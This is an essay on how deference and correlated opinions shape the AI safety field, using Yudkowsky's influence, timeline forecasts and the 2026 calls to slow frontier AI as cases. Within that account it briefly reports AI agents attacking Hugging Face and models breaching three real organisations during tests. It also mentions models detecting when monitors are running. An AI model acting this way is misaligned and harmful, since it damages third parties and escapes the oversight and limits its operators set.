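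Three interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the community was too close to the leading AI companies. Many safety researchers work at these companies, which may bias their judgment in their employer's favour. Their contracts also limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. One respondent to the summit survey described most AI safety fellowships as internship programmes for these companies. If so, many newcomers have a reason to learn what their future employers think before forming their own opinions.

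Junior staff may also keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. In *“Prestige Tax”* (April 2026), James-Hartree invited junior researchers at AI safety organisations to complete an anonymous survey on what they hold back and why. The invitation cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from their supervisors because they feared the social consequences, and evidence that new employees start out willing to speak up but learn to keep quiet within their first year. These findings come from other kinds of workplace, and the survey was meant to find out whether they hold in AI safety. James-Hartree does not appear to have published any results.

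An employee who keeps her objection to herself hasn't necessarily deferred, since she may still believe her supervisor is wrong. But a colleague who hears no objection may conclude that there isn't one and adopt a view that neither of them has checked.

### What papers can show

Researchers have better data on who works together than on who defers to whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its co-authorship network includes 4,564 people, each with at least two papers. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two fields.

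The study then traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of these chains. Randomly shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors lowered this share only to 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and has little to do with the division between the fields. Randomly rewiring the links while keeping each person's number of collaborators the same lowered the share to 38.3%.

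These numbers measure contact between two fields, not deference within AI safety. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many of the field's arguments take place. Co-authorship is mutual, so it doesn't show who listens to whom. A researcher with 200 co-authors may dictate their opinions, learn from them, or mainly run their experiments.

Citations have a direction, but they don't reliably measure deference, because authors cite work they reject, as well as datasets and software that involve no opinion about alignment. No published study seems to have combined citations in AI safety with data on what the authors believed and when they came to believe it.

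Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Other researchers may also have tested some of the claims after publication. Still, a reader who accepted these claims without checking them would have been relying mainly on the original authors.

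Readers sometimes have little choice but to defer. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, analysed 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, including work by five large AI companies, and warned that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. An outsider who adopts the view of a friend at one of these companies may have good reason to trust him, but a study of published papers would not record where her opinion came from.

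## Three cases of agreement around leading voices

Surveys rarely record who held an opinion first or what persuaded everyone else. Dated posts, letters and essays can sometimes show who spoke first, what others could see, whether those who agreed had their own reasons, and what later changed their minds.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the field's priorities

Yudkowsky began writing about dangerous future technologies in the 1990s, so many researchers read him before they had opinions of their own. In about 2016, one of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should make choices. When people asked him why, he said that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, and eventually how to give an AI its values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had told them that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and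 also because it seemed interesting and he knew maths.

Benson-Tilsen adds that the longer explanation was also true. Anyone who had asked for his reasons in 2016 would have heard a sincere and fairly detailed argument, and would probably have counted him as an independent judge. Someone can choose a research topic by deferring to others and learn the arguments for it later, so good reasons for a choice don't prove that the person made it because of them.

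He thinks the whole field made a similar mistake. In his view, Yudkowsky's early influence led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly whatever people can. He calls this a correlated failure caused by deference, because many people neglected the same option at once. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but argues that relying so heavily on even the best thinker was harmful.

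The claim is plausible but hard to check. People who liked mathematics might have chosen technical work no matter who led the field, and a campaign against AGI would have found few listeners in 2016. Yudkowsky also helped make such a campaign possible. Benson-Tilsen himself says, though not with great confidence, that Yudkowsky has done more than anyone else to improve the chance of social victory, by creating LessWrong and the community around it.

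#### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had made several strategic mistakes that seemed obvious at the time. Dai later described the early strong upvote that this comment received. According to Dai, Yudkowsky tried to win by building safe AI first and worried too little that others would copy him. He thought a small team could win that race while also solving the safety problems, and he expected much faster progress on problems such as decision theory than there has been. He also wrote very confidently and did not push back when people deferred to him too much.

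Dai had argued against these mistakes in posts and comments when Yudkowsky was making them. At least some of these objections were public, unlike the private signals in a cascade, but people either didn't read them or gave them too little weight. Dai thought anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions first.

Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take at least a career to master, and that he could not have done it as a young man just starting out. Between about 2016 and 2019, he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai asked what had stopped Benson-Tilsen and others from noticing the mistakes, and suggested youth, a natural wish to defer, Yudkowsky's confident style, or a salary from an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people naturally defer to stay in step with their group, but he rejected the salary as an explanation,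 saying that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. The discussion ended badly, with each misunderstanding the other's argument, and the question of why so few people noticed the mistakes remains open.

Another reader thought Dai's real point might be that people had deferred to the wrong person rather than deferred too much. If people chose the wrong leader, they need better information about whom to trust, but if they deferred too much, the field would still lack enough independent judgments even with a better leader.

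#### Garfinkel and the forecasting record

Whether Yudkowsky deserved so much trust had been a subject of dispute since 2022, when he published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from misaligned AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to him on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel gave examples from Yudkowsky's forecasting record:

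- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to create an AI that would improve itself extremely fast. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

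The first two forecasts failed. The third is still open in principle, but the leading systems have needed enormous computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% then. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He worried that too many people were frightened because they deferred to Yudkowsky, either directly or through "deference cascades", and that newcomers were especially likely to defer.

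Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this was the wrong way to judge a pioneer. He argued that most researchers without embarrassing forecasts have never made any large claims, and called a mixed record "the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that deference should mainly help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities mattered much less. He also warned that judging people by their calibration rewards those who report what they believe after deferring to others, so if everyone then defers to them, the original judgments are relayed second-hand.

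In his example, an organisation's work is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's claims are true, and Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance while everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's number to correct for overconfidence, and then gives it 30% of the weight, gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. A funder who gives his view no special weight gets about 10%. Ngo considered this twofold difference small compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment research.

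Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the difference could be far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's probability of doom was about 99.99%. If that is right, work to prevent a pandemic that could kill everyone matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. With a 50% probability of doom, the same work matters in half of all futures, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo answered that people should work out what each worldview recommends and divide their resources between the recommendations, rather than combine probabilities question by question. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but pointed out that the weight given to each worldview would still matter, since cutting Yudkowsky's from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of the resources.

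Ngo's advice works best for a researcher looking for ideas, who can take a strange argument seriously and then test it. It is less useful to a minister deciding whether to trust an announcement that alignment is solved, because she needs to know how likely the announcement is to be true. Garfinkel similarly replied that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

Ngo also counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruists had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade, and found this shift more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. But if many of them moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, citing their agreement as a reason to trust him is double counting.

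After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of corrections. He said he had not adequately defended his central claim about how much people should defer, and should have either argued for it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he should have explained that his examples were the ones that came to mind first. He would have added further caveats to one example, about Yudkowsky's use of a theorem on rational choice, or removed it. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

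He also stood by his claim that Yudkowsky influenced people through his authority as well as his arguments. He said that "Death with Dignity" had caused a strong reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments, and that he could not imagine the essay having nearly as large an effect if someone else had written it. This is the best evidence of deference in the debate, because readers had little new to evaluate apart from Yudkowsky's opinion. However, nobody measured their beliefs before and after, and the essay may have upset some readers without changing their estimates.

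Arguments have also moved the field away from Yudkowsky. *What just happened?*, a history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, credits Paul Christiano's public writings with much of the shift towards expecting gradual progress. It also describes how influence can spread from one subject to another. When Christiano worked at OpenAI, people took his successful predictions and general thoughtfulness as evidence for the company's strategy. But as the author understands it, Christiano privately opposed part of that strategy, the plan to build larger language models to help alignment research.

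At least one researcher, Benson-Tilsen, took his topic mainly from Yudkowsky, though his account comes about nine years after the event. Others disputed Yudkowsky's strategy in public while he still had great influence. We do not know how many researchers were like Benson-Tilsen, or whether a less deferential field would have tried to persuade the public sooner.

### Forecasts of when AI will transform the world

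Yudkowsky influenced opinions on many subjects, but several leading voices have disagreed about timelines. Short timelines were once unpopular even inside the leading companies. *What just happened?* describes a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike argued to DeepMind's safety team that AGI was about six years away. The author recalls that almost no one else at DeepMind was sympathetic, except its co-founder Shane Legg. At about the same time, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a long document arguing that more computing power would take existing methods most of the way to AGI. Leike and Amodei can't have copied their opinions from a consensus that did not yet exist. But Amodei never published the document, so outsiders could not examine his reasons.

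In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it, and her median date was about 2050. Readers could examine the calculation and put in their own numbers, but the date was much easier to remember.

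In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think an AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Readers who had worked through the report could decide whether to accept this change. Those who had simply deferred to her earlier date were now using an estimate ten years later than hers, and might not have known it.

Daniel Kokotajlo became the best-known advocate of earlier dates. By 2022, he and Cotra were both among the people respondents to Clarke's survey deferred to most. In April 2025, he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people. One of them has explained that the 2027 date came from Kokotajlo alone and was his median when they began writing. He had moved to 2028 before they finished, but changing a nearly complete draft would have taken too much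 work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031.

Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027* let him choose the date because they thought one person's view would make a better scenario than a committee's, and because they found 2027 plausible. This was a sensible way to write a scenario, but it would have been a mistake to count each author as independently forecasting 2027, because by publication it was no longer even Kokotajlo's median.

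By 2026, Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that, which puts his median at about 2031. His dates had moved later, while Cotra's had moved earlier. Conversation between forecasters could have brought their dates closer together, as it did with the students' estimates in Zurich. But the two could also have converged without any copying, by responding to the same news, if AI improved faster than Cotra expected in 2020 and more slowly than Kokotajlo expected in 2025.

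#### An unreal consensus?

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen complains about the people who follow such forecasters. He says most of the money and effort spent on reducing existential risk depends on the presumption that AGI is less than a decade away. He thinks this consensus is somewhat overconfident and "somewhat unreal", because fewer people hold it for their own reasons than it seems. If people named whoever they were relying on, he could criticise that person's argument. Instead he finds himself "taking potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze". He offers some remedies in a follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025).

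This is one person's impression, and because he disagrees with the consensus, he may find it easier to believe that its supporters haven't thought about it. But at least one respondent to Clarke's survey later said much the same about their own timelines.

The people making public forecasts in 2026 do give reasons. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. He says models have progressed from smart high-school student to professional level roughly when he expected, and that he has held the same hypothesis about scaling since 2017. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing his forecast,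 but he held the hypothesis before he founded Anthropic.

The EA Forum contributor who tries to avoid deference cascades gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They say the arguments are good but not clear-cut, and there is no consensus. Taking other people's opinions into account makes their median slightly later, which is the opposite of what we would expect if everyone were drifting towards a fashionable early date.

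Most of these reasons are extrapolations of recent trends in what AI can do, and many forecasters take those trends from METR's measurements, so several people could each think carefully and still make the same mistake.

The best-known forecasters started far apart, published their reasons and changed their dates in different directions, so they clearly did not all copy one another. Their followers are much harder to study, because nobody seems to have asked the same group of AI safety researchers for their timelines and reasons year after year. Without such a survey, we can't tell how many people shortened their timelines because of new models and how many did so because Cotra or Kokotajlo had.

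### The call to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their most capable systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him the same day. Events over the previous months make it less likely that his rivals were simply following a leading voice, although the timing gave that impression.

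| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei describes a substantial slowdown as untenable |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discloses an attack on its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own AI agents were probably responsible |
| 28 July | 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, publish a letter about slowing AI |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the "need" to slow AI development |
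| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
| 4 September | US state lawmakers call on the companies to agree on a pace |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman and Musk endorse it |

#### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI progress. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the signatories. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

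We don't know in what order people signed. The letter was circulating before its publication, as Bloomberg had reported, so early signatories may have known that their own chief executive or chief scientist supported it. But few people can have signed because they saw the full public list. It had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,224 when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), so about 93% of the signatories he counted had signed by the end of the first day.

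The copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The anonymous signatories could not have signed to gain a public reputation, which is some reason to think they were sincere. Only 70 people, about 6%, left a public comment, so we know very little about why the others signed.

Those who did comment gave different kinds of reasons. Dawn Song cited her group's own tests, in which AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan said the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her over a decade in AI, but also mentioned that prominent leaders supported being able to slow down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A signature given for Schulman's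 reason is partly meant to show others that they would not be alone, so it is a poor substitute for an independent estimate of the risk.

Schulman's comment suggests another explanation for the sudden agreement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies increasingly thought that they might need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone. Many employees may have long believed that a slowdown might be needed and said so only when they saw that others would too, like the hidden opponents of a government whom Kuran studied.

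The companies also had a commercial reason to want common rules. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own models after officials examined its capabilities. A company that expects government restrictions may prefer rules that also bind its competitors.

#### The same news, or the same leader?

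The incidents in July gave people another reason to worry. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that it had traced the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July to its own agents. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Each company therefore had direct evidence from its own systems. However, the letter's statement doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face, and some people may have signed before they knew who was behind it.

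Altman can't have taken his opinion from Amodei's essay, because he spoke of a "need" to slow down 45 days before Amodei published it. He might have been following the letter, which had come out the day before he spoke and which his own chief scientist had signed. But the dates fit equally well if he was reacting to what OpenAI had just learned about its agents.

Amodei was not the first to call for a slowdown; his essay followed pressure from politicians and from his own staff. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who urged the companies to agree on a pace immediately. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving because AI companies were putting competition before safety.

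It also marked a change in his own opinion. In January, Amodei had warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes him explaining in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both reasons refer to events after January, so new evidence could explain the change, but we can't rule out that colleagues persuaded him first and he found the reasons afterwards.

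The endorsements came quickly. Puel (2026) published the essay in French at 18:04 UTC on 12 September, in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By 19:47 UTC, Murphy (2026) had reported that Altman and Musk supported it, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. People who respond to a long essay within hours have probably either thought about the subject already or decided to trust its author. Altman claimed the former, saying that the pace of AI had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. A rival who did not want to look like a follower might say the same, but Altman's remark in July makes his claim more believable.

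The leaders who backed Amodei's essay were also endorsing different things. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work, and he connected it with his company's own proposal for a standards body. Musk at first wrote only "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. His company sells computing capacity to Anthropic.

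Even the employees' letter asked for less than Amodei did. As Mowshowitz points out, its signatories wanted governments to prepare a way to slow AI in future, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Counting all of them as supporters of the September proposal would greatly exaggerate how many people had endorsed it.

Altman followed Amodei on the evaluators and said so openly. But before the essay appeared, he and many others had already spoken about whether AI was moving too fast, and some had evidence of their own. That makes simple imitation of Amodei unlikely, but the public record doesn't include the private conversations between companies or what each person believed before July. We also can't judge how strongly the executives held these opinions from their statements alone. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)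 reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

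## When deferring is reasonable, and how to do it openly

When Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment on outside evaluators, he named Amodei, so it was clear that he hadn't come up with the idea independently. People seldom say whom they are following when they adopt a belief, and they disagree about how much anyone should defer.

### The case for deferring

Nobody has time to investigate more than a handful of hard questions. An alignment researcher who refused to defer would have to work out for herself which vaccines to take and whether flossing works before she got to her own subject. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests choosing one question every month or year, starting the long process of becoming an expert on it, and deferring on the rest for now.

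Lewis (2017) went much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally capable person, and should usually believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one tree. Adam is still 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is 60%. Adam has no reason to think himself more reliable than Beatrice, so he should also say 60%.

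Adam can set aside what he saw without wasting it, because his 80% already takes it into account. If he moves to 60% and then goes back up a little because the leaves look so much like oak leaves to him, he is counting the same evidence twice.

If people's errors are independent, averaging ten opinions cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. A person should move further towards other people's views when those people know more. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, because anyone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial.

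Lewis argues that people who reject expert opinion, often by pointing out that the experts are biased or have forecast badly, must also show that they would do better themselves. A critic may be right that safety researchers at AI companies have a financial interest in optimism and still estimate the risk less accurately than they do. If she believes she has a new argument, she can show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds. Lewis thinks, without giving figures, that even the most reputable contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance.

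The researcher Stefan Schubert took a similar position in the comments on Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022). He thinks people naturally put far too much weight on their own beliefs, and that many effective altruists still defer too little. The urn experiments, in which participants copied slightly too little, lend this view some support. Another commenter observed that groups whose members defer a lot cooperate better and get more done, and that such groups have done both terrible and wonderful things.

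Where experts disagree, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. The people surveyed before the 2026 summit put the probability of an existential catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 95%, so a newcomer who took his advice would loosely hold a view somewhere in the middle rather than adopt the number of the person she admired most. Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists dismissed experts in other fields while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders" of their own.

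### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

Someone who adopts another person's conclusion often doesn't learn the reasons for it. *Dangers of deference* points out that she then can't use it well in new situations or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. Suppose a researcher builds monitors because her mentor thinks they are promising, and an experiment then shows that some models can tell when a monitor is running. She should reconsider her work if her mentor's argument depended on models being unable to do this, but otherwise she can carry on. Because she doesn't know his argument, she has to ask him again or ignore the result.

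People can also adopt an opinion that nobody actually holds. For example, an organisation may choose a project because it will look good to the public, and a newcomer may infer that its staff consider the problem especially important. The essay warns that such mistakes become more common when people defer to someone because everyone else does.

The advice to follow experts also leaves open who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of somebody in the early 1940s who wants to know whether vastly more powerful explosives are possible. Most explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A newcomer asking about AI timelines could get very different answers from a forecasting site, Yudkowsky and a typical professor of machine learning. Mathematical proofs can be checked by other people, so an outsider has good reason to trust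 mathematicians whose proofs have survived. There is no comparable test for people who forecast systems that don't exist yet.

Experience inside a community is only a partial substitute. Buck Shlegeris (2020) wrote in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo replied that this fails on questions where the community is systematically wrong. There, longer involvement makes people's opinions worse, and members don't notice because they all share the mistake.

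Examples of people who succeeded after ignoring advice also don't show whether others should ignore it. Savoie answered Schubert by listing organisations that more experienced people had advised against, including Charity Entrepreneurship and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and described their value as extremely high. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud. To judge whether ignoring such advice is wise, we would need to count the failures as well as the successes, and neither side has done so.

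### Better for each person, worse for the group

Deferring can make every member of a group more accurate and the group less accurate at the same time. A comment on the EA Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simple model in which this happens. People guess the weight of a cow one after another. Each looks at the cow, then announces a mixture of what she saw and what the crowd has said so far:

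guess = D × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

D is the share she takes from the crowd. It is the same for everyone after the first person, who has only her own observation. The commenter had run simulations, not yet published, in which the crowd approached the true weight more slowly as D increased.

The formula also gives exact results if the observations are independent and equally noisy. For 100 people, with the typical error of one observation set at 1, they are:

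| Share taken from the crowd (D) | Typical error of the hundredth person's guess | Typical error of the crowd's average | Independent observations the average is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Half | 0.51 | 0.15 | 42 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2.3 |

Suppose 100 people guess in turn, and each takes half of her guess from the earlier ones. The hundredth person's error falls by about half, but the average of all the guesses loses more than half of its information. If each person takes nine-tenths of her guess from the earlier ones, the hundredth person is still much more accurate than she would be alone. But the average contains little more information than two independent observations, because the first few people's errors carry into nearly all the later guesses.

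One person has little reason not to defer. If the other 99 people announce only what they saw, the hundredth can bring her error down to 0.1 by giving their average 99% of the weight. Her announcement counts for only 1% of the crowd's average, so deferring helps her a lot and barely harms the group. But everyone else can reason the same way, and if they all do, the average contains little evidence for anyone to defer to.

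Perfectly careful people could avoid this. The second person would give the first person's guess half the weight, the third would give the second's guess two-thirds, and so on, until the hundredth guess combined all 100 observations equally. But they would have to know the order in which people spoke and how each person had adjusted her guess, and researchers in a large field rarely know either.

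The conflict arises because people use one number for two purposes. The hundredth person wants the best estimate, while everyone else wants to know what she saw. If everyone announces only her own observation and uses the average of these observations for her own decisions, both the hundredth person's estimate and the crowd's average have an error of 0.1. Lewis recommends much the same arrangement. He thinks the view a person forms from her own judgment is usually the more helpful one to publish, and the view she holds after taking others into account is mostly for private use.

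This prevents double counting, but somebody still has to examine the evidence firsthand. A person who intends to defer anyway has little reason to make that effort, and Lewis accepts that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. He wants researchers to keep developing their own theories while admitting that they are probably wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should reach his conclusions independently of the consensus in his field, but that if he became dictator he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. That may be too much to ask of most people. Lewis suspects that many could not spend years on an idea they expected to fail, and that the best researchers may need to be overconfident.

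Publishing independent impressions also doesn't stop people from acting alike. If a hundred researchers publish different opinions and then all join the agenda that looks best on average, nobody is left to find out whether a different agenda would have worked.

### Who should defer, and about what

Savoie thinks general advice to defer more or less is unhelpful, because the right amount depends on the person and the question. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should listen to a mechanic, but a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part. Someone who has read one book about effective altruism can reasonably give to whatever charities GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends. But Savoie thinks it is a real loss when someone with years of experience knows of good opportunities that professional grantmakers have missed,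 yet gives to their funds because she assumes they know better.

He also separates questions of fact from questions that depend on values. GiveWell's research is a good guide to which charities save the most lives, but a weaker guide to how much extra income is worth as much as a life. In AI safety, a newcomer could similarly trust METR's measurements of what models can do without adopting its researchers' opinion of how much risk is acceptable. For Savoie, investigating a question means reading the original arguments and their best critics and checking some of the assumptions, while asking the leader of a local group still counts as deferring.

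His advice conflicts with Lewis's view that even a real expert should give her colleagues' opinions as much weight as her own. Emrik, a commenter on Savoie's post, suggests reconciling the two by considering the person's role. Decision-makers, such as funders, need accurate beliefs and should defer whenever others are better informed. Explorers look for ideas that the community has missed, and should deliberately avoid thinking like everyone else. An explorer who is wrong about most things can still be very useful if she is right about something the others have got wrong. Forecasters need beliefs that are accurate and safe for others to adopt, so they should sometimes report what they thought before deferring. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* adds that explorers should defer mainly about which questions are worth investigating. If someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should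 look into it before adopting it.

Emrik warns that it may not be safe to defer to decision-makers who often defer to others. This matters when one funder dominates a field. If the funder's staff take their estimates of risk from researchers, and other researchers then treat the funder's priorities as further evidence, the same opinions gain authority. But Emrik acknowledges that nobody plays just one role. People also don't usually say which role they are playing, so a minister who hears a researcher praise her own research agenda can't easily tell whether the researcher thinks it will succeed or only that someone should try it.

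#### How much a newcomer needs her own view

People entering AI safety often hear that they must form an inside view. One researcher, who later joined Anthropic, found this advice so stressful that they almost gave up on the field. They still think forming an inside view is worthwhile, mainly because it is hard to stay motivated by work one doesn't believe in, and because research involves many small decisions that depend on knowing why the work matters. But they doubt that a beginner's opinion will be more accurate than the average of several experienced people's. They accept that independent thinking benefits the community, but would not put more than 5% of their effort into it for that reason.

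The same researcher imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but she will get much more done if she picks one at random, adopts that person's view completely and works on the corresponding agenda. This is good advice for choosing work, and it keeps all ten agendas going as long as newcomers choose at random. If most choose the best-known researcher, the field loses that variety. In either case, an outsider would be wrong to count the newcomer as an eleventh independent judge.

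In a 2026 LessWrong essay, another newcomer describes half-jokingly considering an even simpler method: assign a forecaster to each face of a die, roll it, and plan a career around that person's timelines. The writer rejects blind deference in favour of deferring deliberately, which means learning the experts' arguments well enough to update on new evidence, then choosing whose judgment to rely on for the rest. Nobody builds AI timelines entirely from scratch, since that would mean ignoring every existing forecast. The writer also came to see that long reflection on whom to trust can feel rigorous while being a way to avoid the subject itself.

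#### Marking the steps taken on trust

Shlegeris suggests a practical way to keep track of borrowed beliefs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, lets its users write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. The program accepts the step for the time being, so they can check whether the rest of the proof holds together. He thinks people should know where the "sorrys" are in their own arguments. A researcher who works on monitoring might write hers down like this:

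| Step in the argument | Her reason for believing it |
|---|---|
| Future models may misbehave in secret | She read the arguments and found them convincing |
| Monitors catch most such attempts by today's models | She ran the tests |
| They will also catch attempts by more capable models | Sorry: her mentor thinks so |
| Companies will act on the warnings | Sorry: she has never looked into it |

She can still believe that monitoring is worth working on, but she now knows what news would give her reason to reconsider. Listeners can also tell that her view is independent evidence on the first two steps but not on the third, which matters most for very capable systems.

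Shlegeris made this mistake himself. A short argument convinced him that AI safety research was valuable, and he did not notice that it assumed, among other things, that researchers could do useful work before knowing what technology would produce very capable AI. He still accepted the conclusion ten years later. He wants a community in which people can say they don't follow a step without seeming to challenge the conclusion, and in which nobody looks foolish for trusting a colleague. He adds that real arguments are often more like collections of small considerations than proofs, so a list of steps won't suit every belief.

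### Saying where an opinion came from

The simplest practice is to name the person one is relying on. Clarke gives examples of what people could say about their timelines. They could say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they got a median of 2030 by putting their own numbers into her model after half an hour's thought and don't know whether its assumptions are right.

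*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends giving an unadjusted probability alongside any adjusted one. It also suggests sending critics to the person deferred to. Someone who believes a claim because Carol does can say so, add that Carol has answered her critics well so far, and invite the critic to debate her. If Carol loses the argument, her followers have a reason to change their minds. They can also say in advance what would make them stop trusting her, such as a serious error in her published reasoning. The essay describes deferring openly as respectable, and deferring while pretending not to as the least respectable course. It favours holding leading voices to a stricter duty to debate, but acknowledges that this may be unfair to people who never asked for followers.

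To see what disclosure adds, suppose a well-known forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research within ten years. Ruth and Omar each form their own estimate, then move it halfway towards the forecaster's.

| | Independent impression | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 55% |
| Omar | 10% | 45% |
| Average | 20% | 50% |

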